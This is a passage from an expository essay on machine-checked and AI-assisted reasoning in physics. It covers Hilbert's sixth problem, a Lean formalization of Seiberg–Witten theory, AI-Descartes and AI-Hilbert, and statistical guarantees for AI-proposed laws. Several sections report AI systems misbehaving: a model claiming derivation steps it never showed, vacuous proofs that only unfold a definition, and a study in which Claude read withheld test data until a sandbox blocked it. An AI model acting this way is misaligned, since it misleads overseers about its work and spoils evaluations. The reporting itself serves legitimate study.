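1. **From spheres to a gas.** The spheres become more numerous and smaller while Nε² stays fixed (in three dimensions). Their total volume is proportional to Nε³, so it shrinks to nothing and the gas is extremely dilute. The Boltzmann equation then describes how many particles have each position and velocity.
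2. **From a gas to a fluid.** The rate of collisions, which is proportional to Nε², grows without limit. Depending on the initial conditions, the gas then obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, with an equation for heat, or the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

Oscar Lanford carried out the first step in 1975, but only for very short times. The second step needs the Boltzmann equation to hold for longer and longer times as collisions become more frequent. Deng and colleagues extended the first step to these longer times.

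If a derivation of this kind is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as the premises all being true. That probability can be much lower than the probability of any one premise. For example, ten independent premises that are each 95% likely have only about a 60% chance of all being true. The conclusion may also have evidence that doesn't come from the premises.

The premises here are strictly false of any real gas, because molecules attract one another and are not perfect spheres. Evidence that the premises are nearly true supports the conclusion only if someone also shows that small departures from them make little difference. Krippendorf and colleagues want physicists to state such error bounds as explicit hypotheses in their theorems.

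The bounds in this theorem are far from everyday conditions. The first step requires Nε², multiplied by other factors that are at least 1, to be much smaller than √(ln |ln ε|), with lengths measured in box widths. For air in a box one metre wide, Nε² is about three million and the square root is about 1.8. Confidence that the fluid equations describe air therefore still comes mainly from experiments on air.

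*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the derivation produces a rescaled gas rather than a true fluid, and that the problem remains open at other densities. Supporters describe the scope similarly. *On particles and waves* (2026), an account of the work that won Deng a Fields Medal, credits Deng and his two coauthors with solving the problem for a rarefied gas of hard spheres. The two sides disagree mostly about how much Hilbert asked for, and neither claims that the derivation covers a dense liquid. For similar reasons, OpenAI's theorem about blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations is not a theorem about water.

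### Finding the fault when a prediction fails

In 1747 Alexis Clairaut calculated that under Newton's law of gravitation the Moon's orbit should turn only about half as fast as astronomers observed. He proposed adding a term to the law. Two years later he found that the law needed no change and that his approximation had left out terms too large to ignore.

A machine-checked derivation would have prevented this mistake. To prove that the law implied the slower rate, Clairaut would have had to prove that the missing terms were negligible, which they were not, or assume this as an explicit hypothesis. That hypothesis would then have been an obvious thing to check when the prediction failed.

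The theorem `refute` takes as premises that a law implies a prediction and that the prediction is false. Physicists normally have to trust pages of algebra for the first premise, but with a certified derivation, the kernel has checked it. If the prediction fails, the fault lies in one of the stated assumptions or in the measurement, not in the algebra.

Take a theorem about a pendulum. If the angle θ obeys

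θ″ = −(g/L)θ

where θ″ is the angle's acceleration, g the strength of gravity and L the length, then each full swing takes 2π√(L/g). For a pendulum one metre long, that is 2.01 seconds. A student releases one from 30° and measures 2.04 seconds. The possible culprits are the length, the value of g, the timer and the equation, and nobody needs to go through the algebra again. Here the equation is at fault, because gravity pulls the pendulum back in proportion to sin θ, which is about 5% less than θ at 30°. With sin θ in the equation, the predicted time is 2.04 seconds.

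A machine-checked derivation can rule out a mistake in the derivation as the reason a prediction failed, but only if the formal statement matches the prediction that people test. If a separate program calculates the number, an error in that program could also explain the failure. Readers may overlook assumptions inside definitions, and a single assumption can exclude many possibilities. A formal derivation of the orbit of Uranus would have included the premise that only known bodies exert forces on it, which excludes forces from any undiscovered planet. As Duhem argued, logic does not show which assumption is false, so astronomers would still have needed to find Neptune.

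### When a proof lends false authority

A checked derivation helps most when the assumptions are well supported and the reasoning is difficult. In some fields the assumptions are doubtful and the reasoning is easy. Suppose a historian assumes that every unpaid army mutinies, adds that a certain army went unpaid, and concludes that it mutinied. Lean would accept the one-line proof, but all the doubt is in the first assumption. Krippendorf and colleagues name history as a field where formalization could do harm, because AI could make a result look verified and so provide a "false certificate of value".

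A machine-checked theorem in physics can have an impressive name even though its proof only unfolds a definition. For example, an AI system might define a closed system as one whose energy never changes and then prove a theorem called `energy_conservation`. The proof would be valid, but it would derive nothing from the laws of motion, and a reader would have to look up the definition to find that out.

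## Can physics without rigorous proofs be checked by machine?

Most results in theoretical physics, unlike the stability condition, Stein's lemma and the adsorption formulas, don't come with written mathematical arguments that someone could translate into Lean. Douglas (2026) explains in *Axioms for physical reasoning* that physicists trust these results because the reasoning is coherent, independent calculations agree, and the conclusions fit experiments. Results in quantum field theory, which describes particles and forces, are especially far from rigorous proof, because a proof would often have to start by constructing the theory itself. For the forces between gluons, that construction is part of a Millennium Prize problem.

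### What AI systems get wrong

AI systems now produce physics arguments too. Douglas claims that their characteristic error is to hallucinate an assumption, presenting an unphysical premise as if they had derived it. Software can catch an algebra mistake, but only someone who knows the field is likely to notice a false premise. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz describes supervising Claude through more than 110 drafts of a paper and finding his own expertise essential for judging its accuracy.

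Benchmarks support a narrower version of the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, changed the conditions in published physics to make 43 problems, and five models worked out the consequences with and without tools for algebra and search. Without tools, the models made 123 calculation errors and 70 conceptual ones. With tools, they made 67 and 75. Conceptual errors therefore became the largest group only after the calculation errors had fallen by almost half. (The models' reasoning budgets also differed between the two settings, so the tools may not explain the whole change.)

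The strongest models rarely make conceptual errors when a problem states its assumptions. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, and twelve scored above 95%. Even so, one strong model, Kimi K3, derived the right formula for a charge and then rescaled it to the usual textbook convention, although the problem specified a different one. This is close to the error Douglas has in mind.

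A model can also give a correct answer after a bad derivation. An AI judge found that, on average, 7.2% of a model's correct answers did not follow from the reasoning it gave. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that made a quantity equal to 2 in every case. It then gave the correct formula, which depends on a parameter, and credited "careful sign tracking" that it never showed.

### The Seiberg–Witten solution in Lean

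Douglas took a famous result that nobody can prove rigorously and used Lean to separate its assumptions from their consequences. The result, which Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out in 1994, describes exactly how an idealized relative of the strong nuclear force behaves at low energies. In their solution, the geometry of a family of curves gives the strength of the force and the masses of certain particles.

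In the simplest case, called SU(2), the curves are

y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴

where Λ is a fixed energy scale and u labels the possible lowest-energy states. The right-hand side factors into (x² − u − Λ²)(x² − u + Λ²), so two of its roots merge when u is Λ² or −Λ². At each of these singular points a charged particle becomes massless.

Douglas's version turns the physical premises into eight named hypotheses, which in rough terms are:

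| Name | Physical postulate |
|---|---|
| H0 | At low energies only forces like electromagnetism remain |
| H1 | A single function F determines the strength of the force |
| H2 | The theory is singular exactly where a charged particle becomes massless |
| H3 | Going around a singular point changes the charges in a way that the massless particle determines |
| H4 | Physicists are free to choose which charges to call electric and which magnetic |
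| H5 | A discrete symmetry rearranges the states but keeps singular ones singular |
| H6 | Where the force is weak, F has a known form plus a series of corrections |
| H7 | Changing Λ changes F in a known way |

Douglas uses axioms in Lean only for classical mathematics that Mathlib lacks. A dictionary of explicit definitions links the mathematics to the physics. For example, it defines a particle's mass as the size of a combination of periods, which are integrals around loops on the curve. Keeping the mathematical and physical vocabularies separate makes it harder to mistake a physical assumption for mathematics.

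One theorem shows that the SU(2) solution is unique, apart from the choice of which charges to call electric. For this theorem, `#print axioms` lists Lean's three standard axioms and two classical facts about complex functions. The list omits the physical postulates because Lean does not treat hypotheses as axioms. Readers have to look for the postulates in the theorem's statement and definitions.

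The project also proved what Seiberg and Witten had assumed, that there are exactly two singular points. For a broad class of curves, the other hypotheses imply that the number is 12ℓ − 10 for some positive whole number ℓ, which allows 2 but also 14. An explicit curve with 14 singular points shows that those hypotheses are not enough to prove there are exactly two, but they are enough once H7 is added.

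### Hypotheses that are too weak or too strong

A kernel will accept hypotheses that nothing can satisfy, as well as hypotheses that are always true and so add nothing to a theorem. Douglas found both kinds in early versions of the project.

The first version treated τ, the strength of the force, as a function with a single value for each u. External review showed that τ would then have to be constant. The imaginary part of τ is always positive, so (τ − i)/(τ + i) has absolute value below 1. A bounded complex-differentiable function can be extended across isolated missing points, here the singular ones, and by Liouville's theorem such a function on the whole complex plane is constant. The hypothesis therefore allowed only a trivial theory, in which particles do not interact. In the actual solution, τ can change when u circles a singular point and returns, just as √u changes sign when u circles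 0. The corrected version defines τ on patches that contain no such loops.

The first version of H3 ruled nothing out, because it required only that a certain transformation of the charges exist, which it always does. The corrected version requires that the transformation connect two actual patches of the solution.

H6 was still empty after several rounds of corrections. For SU(2), it writes F as

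F(a) = known terms + c₁(a)Λ⁴ + c₂(a)Λ⁸ + …

where a is one of the periods. If Λ has a single fixed value, every F fits this pattern. Subtract the known terms from F, divide by Λ⁴, call the result c₁, and set the other coefficients to zero.

Douglas used a test for vacuity to find the problem. For any hypothesis that some object exists, the test is whether anything prevents someone from working backwards to that object from what the hypothesis is supposed to constrain. Nothing prevented it here, because the hypothesis left out the physical requirement that the coefficients not depend on Λ, which implies that doubling a divides c₁ by 4. A coefficient invented to fit an arbitrary F would normally fail this condition.

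The corrected H6, as printed in the paper, seems too strong because it also requires c₁ to be differentiable everywhere, including at a = 0. Each halving of a multiplies c₁ by 4, so c₁ would grow without limit near 0 unless it were zero everywhere. The same argument applies to the other coefficients, so this version of H6 rules out corrections that the real solution contains. The SU(2) uniqueness theorem avoids the problem because it uses only a weaker form of H6.

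H5 was also too strong at first, because it followed a textbook claim that fails as stated. For SU(2), the claim implies that the symmetry must act four times before every state returns to where it started, but two are enough. The symmetry multiplies an underlying field φ by i, so φ returns to its original value after four applications. But u is proportional to φ², so each application changes u to −u, and the second changes it back. Douglas noticed this when trying to prove that the real solution satisfies H5.

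AI-written formalizations can be empty in a related way. *FormalScience* (2026) gives the example of Gauss's law for gravity, which relates the gravitational field on a closed surface to the mass inside. Physicists derive it with a theorem about integrals. In the Lean version, S, V₁ and V₂ are just numbers assumed to satisfy V₁ = 4πG × V₂ and S = V₁. The proof substitutes one equation into the other to get S = 4πG × V₂, so the hypotheses already contain everything that needed proving.

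### Numerical checks and review

Douglas also reports 278 numerical checks of the project's assumptions and results, in nine suites. They run at 30 to 40 digits of precision in software that shares no code or authorship with the Lean files. Some confirm classical identities at sample points. Others established how the curve's shape depends on u by integrating around the curve and comparing six candidate formulas, instead of taking the formula from the literature. Two discrepancies came from mistakes in the checks.

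Numerical checks cannot show that an axiom is strong enough. One proposed set of axioms about elliptic integrals passed 62 checks at 40-digit precision, and an AI reviewer still rejected it. The axioms guaranteed that a suitable value exists at each point, but not that there is a choice of values that varies smoothly from point to point.

For example, every complex number has a square root, and checks at any number of points would confirm this, but nobody can choose one root for each number so that the choice varies continuously all the way around zero. The axioms also lacked some limits at the boundary and did not specify which transformation belonged to which singular point. They could all have been true and still too weak to prove the intended theorems. Douglas's project adopted a corrected set only after a further review.

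Proofs can also fail to reveal mistakes. For a while, the project described a singular point with a matrix of the wrong type, which contradicted the physics. Lean still accepted the proofs because the matrix had every property they relied on.

### What remains unproved

The SU(2) results rest on five classical theorems that Douglas keeps as axioms because anyone can look up their proofs. Constructing F and verifying that the explicit solution satisfies H3 are both unfinished. The generalization from SU(2) to SU(N) depends on one large axiom about how periods vary, which nobody has yet proved in Lean.

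The physical postulates remain assumptions, though some could become theorems. For example, supersymmetry, a symmetry between two kinds of particle, implies a minimum mass for each charge, and the proof is mostly linear algebra. This proof would supply the core of H2, but nobody can yet prove that the quantum theory exists. The dictionary entries, like any definitions, can be tested but not proved.

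### A formula for gluons

In February 2026 AI models contributed a new result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and people checked it without Lean. Physicists use a number called a scattering amplitude to calculate the probability of a particular collision. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, which describes its spin relative to its motion. Physicists often presumed that the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon has negative helicity, at least at tree level, the simplest approximation. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues found an exception in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026).

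The standard argument relies on counting vectors. With n gluons, the amplitude contains n polarization vectors, which describe the gluons' spins. A convenient choice of these vectors makes them all perpendicular to one another, so each has to be multiplied by a momentum rather than by another polarization vector, and at most n − 2 momenta are available. But this choice requires dividing by quantities that are zero when the momenta line up in a special way. The argument therefore holds only if they do not line up that way, and a formal version would have had to include this condition as a hypothesis.

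The physicists worked out the exceptional amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression has 32 terms. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons in part of the special region:

A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Each s and t is the sign, +1 or −1, of a quantity calculated from the momenta, so A is always 1, 0 or −1.

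The guess still needed a proof. An internal OpenAI model worked for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. OpenAI called this a "formal proof". On the Lean community's forum, Huschenbeth (2026, *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*) asked what that meant, and David Michael Roberts replied that it was probably an ordinary written proof.

The physicists then spent a week checking the solution by hand, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). They confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds each amplitude from smaller pieces and is equivalent to the standard calculation. They also tested it against identities that every correct amplitude obeys, including Weinberg's soft theorem, which determines how an amplitude behaves as a gluon's energy approaches zero. A wrong formula might still satisfy these identities,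 but satisfying the recursion for every n proves the formula, given the theory.

Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out that the physicists chose the problem and the special region, following up earlier work by Witten and others. The models worked from premises people had supplied, so their success is little evidence about how often AI systems invent premises. A month later the same group extended the result to gravitons, the particles of gravity, again with GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that checking and writing up took most of the effort.

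### When independent routes agree

Physicists trust the Seiberg–Witten solution partly because three ways of calculating F agree: calculations that apply when forces are weak, the geometry of the curve, and Nikita Nekrasov's sum over instantons, which are brief fluctuations of the field. Mathematicians have since proved that Nekrasov's sum matches the curve, so an isolated mistake in either is very unlikely. But as Douglas notes, the sum describes the physical theory only if the instanton expansion is exact. H6 makes a similar assumption, so the agreement gives H6 little independent support.

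Suppose a shared assumption is 90% likely to be true, and each route has its own 20% chance of some other mistake. One route alone justifies about 72% confidence in the result. If a second route agrees, and mistaken routes almost never agree by accident, confidence rises to nearly 90%. Further routes cannot raise it above 90%, because if the shared assumption is false, they will all lead to the same wrong answer.

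This happened with the Moon in the 1740s. Leonhard Euler and Jean d'Alembert, working separately, got the same wrong rate for its orbit as Clairaut, because their approximations also left out important terms.

AI reviewers may share mistakes in a similar way. Douglas wrote the formalization with heavy use of Claude and had Gemini and Codex cross-check it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Both studies looked at other tasks and mostly older models, so the figures may differ for reviews of physics. Still, agreement between two versions of GPT-5.2 was much weaker evidence for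 the gluon formula than the proof was.

*Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) later recovered the four-gluon amplitude through a calculation in curved spacetime. It used the same kind of rule for handling division by zero as Guevara's group, so the agreement supports the algebra more than the rule. Physicists have considered other rules for the setting of the original result, a spacetime with two dimensions of time. Experiments cannot test the exception directly, because the momenta of real gluons in ordinary spacetime cannot line up in the required way.

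## Can a machine search for laws that fit the data and also follow from known theory?

GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the gluon formula from a few worked cases, and another model then proved it from the theory. Scientists more often start from measurements and want a formula that fits them and also follows from laws they already accept. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Ordinary regression only adjusts the numbers in a formula whose form someone has already chosen, while symbolic regression also searches for the form by combining variables and constants with operations such as division and square roots.

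When data are scarce, many formulas fit equally well. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of AI-Feynman, a program that recovered all 100 laws in a test based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures when it had 100,000 exact data points for each law. With ten slightly noisy points per law, it recovered only 40 of 81. Two systems, AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert, try to make up for scarce data by using known theory.

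### AI-Descartes: fit first, then derive

Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, supply their system with measurements and a list of axioms that describe the accepted theory. It then works in three steps:

1. Symbolic regression produces several formulas that fit the data.
2. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X tries to derive each formula from the axioms.
3. For formulas it cannot derive, the system calculates how far their predictions are from what the axioms imply, both at the data points and across the whole range of the data.

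The first test was Kepler's third law, which relates the time two bodies take to orbit each other to their masses and the distance between them. The axioms were Newton's law of gravitation and some basic mechanics. One dataset covered a few binary stars, which are pairs of stars in orbit around each other. With the distance d in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the masses m₁ and m₂ in solar masses and the period p in years, the correct law is p = √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)). Symbolic regression produced these candidates:

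| Formula for p | Largest error against the data | Largest error against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| a sum of four terms, one of them 1/(d²m₁²) | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| (√d³ + m₁³m₂/√d) / √(m₁ + m₂) | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% |

The last formula is almost exactly Kepler's law, even though it fits the data worst. The prover could not derive it, because it has 0.9967 where the exact law has 1. It could not derive any of the other candidates for Kepler's law either.

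Checking the whole range also revealed a large error in a formula for planets around other stars. The formula was at most 16% off at the data points, but elsewhere in the same range it gave orbital periods more than 550 times too long.

The prover did better with Langmuir's theory of gas adsorption on a surface, because Cornelio and colleagues let it treat the fitted numbers as unknowns. Symbolic regression gave p/(0.709p + 0.157) for the amount of gas adsorbed at pressure p. The prover had to show that the theory implies p/(c₁p + c₂) for some positive c₁ and c₂. The theory does imply this, with c₁ = 1/S₀ and c₂ = 1/(S₀K), where S₀ is the number of sites and K measures how strongly the gas sticks.

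But in both adsorption datasets, the only formula with a proof had the worst fit of the seven the paper lists. For isobutane gas on silicalite, a porous form of silica, it predicted only about half the adsorption measured at the lowest pressure. Two of the better formulas have the form that Langmuir's theory gives for a surface with two kinds of site, but the prover ran out of time before confirming this. A user who accepted only formulas with proofs would therefore have chosen a theory with one kind of site for a material that seems to have two.

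### A certificate for Kepler's third law

When the axioms are polynomial equations, a derivation can take a form that anyone can check by hand. Suppose a light planet circles a star of mass M at distance r, with period p and angular speed ω. Two axioms describe it, each written as a quantity that equals zero:

g₁ = GM − ω²r³

g₂ = ωp − 2π

The first holds if gravity supplies exactly the force that keeps the planet on its circle. The second holds if the planet goes around once per period. Kepler's third law for this case is GMp² − 4π²r³ = 0, and the certificate consists of two multipliers, p² for the first axiom and r³(ωp + 2π) for the second:

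GMp² − 4π²r³ = p²g₁ + r³(ωp + 2π)g₂

We can check this by multiplying out the right-hand side. The first product is GMp² − ω²r³p², and the second is r³(ω²p² − 4π²), or ω²r³p² − 4π²r³. The terms with ω cancel, leaving the left-hand side. If g₁ and g₂ are both zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is too.

Lean can check the same certificate:

```
theorem kepler (G M r p w : ℝ)
    (h₁ : G * M - w^2 * r^3 = 0)
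    (h₂ : w * p - 2 * Real.pi = 0) :
    G * M * p^2 - 4 * Real.pi^2 * r^3 = 0 := by
  linear_combination p^2 * h₁ + r^3 * (w * p + 2 * Real.pi) * h₂
```

The last line contains the two multipliers, and the tactic `linear_combination` does the algebra.

The certificate does not show that the first axiom, g₁ = 0, holds for real planets. Suppose gravity were inversely proportional to distance instead of to its square. The first axiom would then be GM − ω²r² = 0, and the multipliers p² and r²(ωp + 2π) would prove GMp² − 4π²r² = 0 just as rigorously. A planet's period would be proportional to its distance from the Sun, so Jupiter, at 5.2 times the Earth's distance, would take 5.2 years to orbit. Only observation shows that this axiom is wrong, because Jupiter actually takes 11.9 years.

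### AI-Hilbert: search for the law and its proof together

AI-Descartes doesn't use the theory until it has a list of formulas, so it can miss the right one entirely. AI-Hilbert looks for the law and the multipliers at the same time:

1. The user writes the axioms as polynomial equations or inequalities and specifies which variables people can measure.
2. The program writes the unknown law q, and a multiplier for each axiom, as sums of all possible terms up to some degree. Each term has an unknown coefficient.
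3. It requires q to contain the quantity of interest, such as the period, and to leave out unmeasured quantities, such as ω or the gravitational force.
4. An optimization program chooses the coefficients that make the following total as small as possible:

(misfit between q and the data) + λ × (distance between q and the theory)

The distance is zero if the multipliers prove q exactly. The user chooses λ, which determines how much the theory counts relative to the data. If all the axioms are equations, multiplying out gives linear equations for the coefficients, which computers solve efficiently. Multipliers for inequalities must never be negative, so the program builds them from sums of squares.

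AI-Hilbert needs no data when it has a complete set of correct axioms. It derived the formula for the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves, which AI-Feynman had failed to find from data. The problem had 416,392 candidate terms. Setting it up took four hours on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory, and solving it took less than seven seconds.

Data can replace missing axioms. Cory-Wright and colleagues tested this on Kepler's law with noiseless simulated measurements. Their program needed 71 data points to recover the law with no axioms, and 46 with every axiom except the one that defines the center of mass. With fewer points, it returned wrong formulas that still fitted the data almost perfectly.

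On 17 test problems, AI-Hilbert recovered every law, while the best of four other systems recovered 12, most of them only up to constants. The simulated data had ten points per problem and 1% noise. The comparison favored AI-Hilbert because the other systems received no axioms and AI-Descartes ran without its theorem prover. All 17 laws were already known, so people could choose axioms sufficient to derive them.

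AI-Hilbert cannot handle derivatives or exponentials directly, which excludes much of physics unless someone first rewrites the problem. It also failed on problems with more than 15 variables when the multipliers had degree 20 or more.

Its certificates also need checking. The optimizer works with rounded numbers, so one law contains 16.76 where the exact value is 16π/3, and a strict checker would reject the rounded version. A page of algebra shows that the 2023 preprint also prints one of the five multipliers for Kepler's law with the wrong sign, and the certificate does not multiply out until the sign is reversed.

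### Rival axioms for a moving clock

Both systems were also tried on a case where two theories disagree. According to Einstein, a clock that moves at speed v ticks more slowly than one at rest. The standard derivation uses an imaginary clock in which light bounces between two mirrors a distance d apart. When the clock is at rest, a tick lasts 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. When the clock moves sideways, the light has to follow a slanted path. If a tick lasts t, the clock moves vt/2 while the light crosses from one mirror to the other, so by Pythagoras the length L of each crossing satisfies

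L² = d² + (vt/2)²

The rival axioms give different speeds for light along this path:

- **Einstein's axiom.** The speed is still c, so 2L = ct. Substituting for L gives c²t² = 4d² + v²t², and therefore t = (2d/c)/√(1 − v²/c²). The moving clock runs slow.
- **The Newtonian axiom.** Light picks up the clock's motion, as a ball thrown from a moving train would, so its speed is √(c² + v²). Then (c² + v²)t² = 4d² + v²t², and t = 2d/c. The clock keeps time.

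Both versions are consistent, so a theorem prover gives no reason to prefer either. The data came from seven atomic-clock measurements at speeds of up to 36 metres per second. At that top speed, a clock slows by about seven parts in a thousand trillion.

AI-Descartes did not find Einstein's formula. Its simplest candidate was a slowdown of 0.00563v², in parts per thousand trillion, while Einstein's formula gives roughly 0.00556v² at low speeds. The candidate stays within 2% of Einstein's formula up to a third of the speed of light. These experiments included no clocks near that speed, so the 2% figure measures agreement with Einstein's theory, not with nature. None of the candidates agreed with the Newtonian axioms even at the speeds in the data, so Cornelio and colleagues ruled those axioms out.

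AI-Hilbert received both light-speed axioms at once. This is risky because contradictory axioms imply everything, so every possible law would have a distance of zero from the theory. Cory-Wright and colleagues therefore gave each axiom an on/off switch, allowed at most five of the six axioms to be on, and required one of the two rivals to be off. In six seconds the program switched off the Newtonian axiom and returned

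c²f² = f₀²(c² − v²)

where f is the moving clock's frequency and f₀ is the frequency of a clock at rest. This is Einstein's formula, with both sides squared.

The same method worked when the false axiom was a formula for orbital periods that ignores the smaller body's mass. The formula is a good approximation for planets, but the two masses in a binary star are comparable, and four observations of binary stars were enough to reject it.

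These tests show that data can select between axioms that people have written down. The physicists of 1905 had a much harder problem, because nobody had given them a list that included the right axiom or told them which two axioms conflicted.

### Does derivability protect old theories?

A law that contradicts accepted theory cannot be derived from it. If astronomers in 1915 had accepted only formulas that follow from Newton's laws, they would have rejected Einstein's formula for Mercury's orbit however well it fitted the observations. Srivastava, Lenchner and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAT*, acknowledge that a background theory may steer a search away from a good formula. Their software generates artificial theories for testing discovery systems, including some with axioms designed to conflict with the data.

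The best argument for using derivability anyway is that accepted theories summarize a lot of past evidence. Cory-Wright and colleagues describe an axiom as equivalent to infinitely many observations, since it rules out every law that disagrees with it. This is why their program needed fewer data points when it had more axioms. But a false axiom rules out laws in the same way, and if the user insists on an exact derivation from it, no finite amount of data can outweigh it.

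A smaller λ lets the data override the theory, but no theorem gives its correct value. Mercury's unexplained motion was less than one part in ten million of the angle the planet travels around the Sun. Almost any setting that allows for ordinary measurement error would also have allowed for this discrepancy and kept Newton's law.

Bell inequalities show the opposite danger, that a formula can follow from plausible assumptions and still be false of the world. Suppose A, B and C are three quantities that can each be only +1 or −1. At least two of them must be equal, so

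P(A = B) + P(A = C) + P(B = C) ≥ 1

AI-Hilbert derived this inequality with a certificate that amounts to noting that the left-hand side equals 1 plus twice the probability that all three quantities are equal. Experiments on quantum particles violate the inequality, which is possible because the proof assumes that the three quantities have a joint probability distribution. A system that required laws to be derivable would have accepted the inequality and rejected the correct quantum predictions.

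Derivability is therefore safer as a way to sort proposed laws than as a reason to reject them. A well-fitting formula that follows from accepted theory needs less new evidence. If a well-fitting formula doesn't follow from the theory, the data may be bad, or an axiom may be missing or false, and scientists have to find out which.

### Working backwards to a missing axiom

Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, automate part of that investigation. Their system takes a law that the known axioms cannot explain and looks for an additional axiom that would explain it. The certificate for Kepler's law shows how. Suppose astronomers know the law, which is q = 0 with q = GMp² − 4π²r³, and they know that g₂ = 0, but they have never thought of g₁. Rearranging the certificate gives

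q − r³(ωp + 2π)g₂ = p²(GM − ω²r³)

The left-hand side is zero, so the right-hand side is too. That means either p is zero or GM = ω²r³. Since p can't be zero for an orbiting planet, GM = ω²r³ is the missing axiom. AI Noether does this factoring without knowing the certificate in advance. It splits the solutions of the known equations into separate pieces, takes the equations that define each piece, and tests whether adding any one of them makes the law derivable.

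There may be more than one answer. If the missing axiom is g₂ instead, the same method gives r³(ωp + 2π)(ωp − 2π) = 0, so the law would follow from ωp = −2π as well as from ωp = 2π. AI Noether returned a spurious candidate of this kind in its Kepler test. A person has to discard it because a negative period makes no sense here.

Srivastava and colleagues removed one axiom at a time from nine theories, and their system recovered nearly all of the removed axioms. When two or three axioms were missing at once, it succeeded in 37 of 100 cases across six theories. All the axioms had to be polynomial equations.

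The system uses no data, so a proposed axiom has no support beyond the law it was chosen to explain. Le Verrier similarly proposed the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's motion, but Vulcan did not exist. Adding axioms also cannot repair a theory that contradicts the new law, because someone first has to decide which old axiom to give up.

### Successors that rely less on axioms

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, presents AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert as examples of the reasoning that future AI scientists will need. Several newer systems instead use little or no explicit background theory. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a program that receives no physical axioms. It finds laws for particular mechanical systems, extends them to others and uses algebra to remove redundant ones. According to *ERBench* (2026), the program combines specific findings into a hierarchy of more general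 laws. Starting without axioms avoids a bias toward those of an old theory, but leaves no independent theory to narrow the search.

Language models use accepted theory even when nobody supplies axioms. *From Data to Theory* (2026) tested agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 on laws of materials. Both recovered the Hall–Petch equation, which relates a metal's strength to the size of its grains, and the Paris law for the growth of cracks. When no standard equation existed, the agents proposed some useful formulas, but their answers varied considerably from run to run. A bias toward familiar laws is harder to examine in these agents than in AI-Hilbert, where a user can read the list of axioms and remove one.

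*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places agents in simulated worlds with hidden force laws, so remembering known laws helps them less. The agents choose experiments within a fixed budget and then commit to a law. The benchmark scores how well that law predicts motions the agent has not seen, and whether the agent's explanation agrees with one written by people.

*ALDER* (2026) also lets an agent experiment and revise its equations, while a separate program fits the coefficients. The system tests each equation on independent data instead of deriving it from axioms. If no equation passes before the budget runs out, the system returns no law.

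## What can a statistical test guarantee, whoever proposed the theory?

ALDER accepts an equation only after testing it on data that was not used to find it. Like a proof, such a test can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on who or what proposed the equation. But the guarantee is about how often the test makes a certain kind of mistake, not whether the equation is true.

### Fresh data

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually an accepted law or the claim that some effect does not exist. The test computes a p-value from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of getting a p-value of α or less is at most α. A scientist who rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is at most 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is true.

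The proposer can choose the hypothesis in any way, even by having a program try a billion formulas on old data, as long as the choice does not depend on the data used for the test. For each hypothesis the proposer might have picked, the chance of a false alarm on fresh data is at most 5%, so the overall chance, which is an average of these, is also at most 5%.

The data must be fresh, and an AI system may not respect a request to leave them alone. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write about 50 programs under each of several conditions and told it where the test data file was. With ordinary instructions, no program tried to read the file. When the instructions rewarded only accuracy and told the model to load any test data it could find, every working program read it. None could do so in a sandbox that did not contain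 the file.

A checker can keep test data fresh by withholding them from the proposer, without having to trust the proposer. This does not work for public data that may have been in a language model's training data. The safest test data are measurements people make after the proposer commits to a hypothesis.

### False alarms and false discoveries

When a test has a 5% false-alarm rate, far more than 5% of the claims it accepts can be false. In a simulation by Sargsyan, a system tests 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 describe real effects. At the 5% level, about 90 of the 1,800 false hypotheses pass, along with 128 (64%) of the 200 true ones. About 41% of the accepted claims are therefore false.

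Suppose a worse proposer had supplied 2,000 hypotheses, only 20 of them true. The same test would accept about 99 false hypotheses and 13 true ones, so nearly nine in ten accepted hypotheses would be false. The test's false-alarm rate is the same for both proposers, but the worse proposer's accepted hypotheses are less reliable.

The LORD method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of discoveries that are false. It sets a p-value threshold for each test, which becomes stricter after a run of tests without a discovery and looser after a discovery. In Sargsyan's simulation, LORD kept the rate to 1.1%, below its 5% target, but found only 29% of the real effects.

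This guarantee holds for bad proposers as well as good ones, because a bad proposer soon has little budget left. But it requires someone to count every test, including failures that a proposer might prefer to leave out. Sargsyan's software therefore makes it impossible to run a test without updating the budget.

### Stopping at any time

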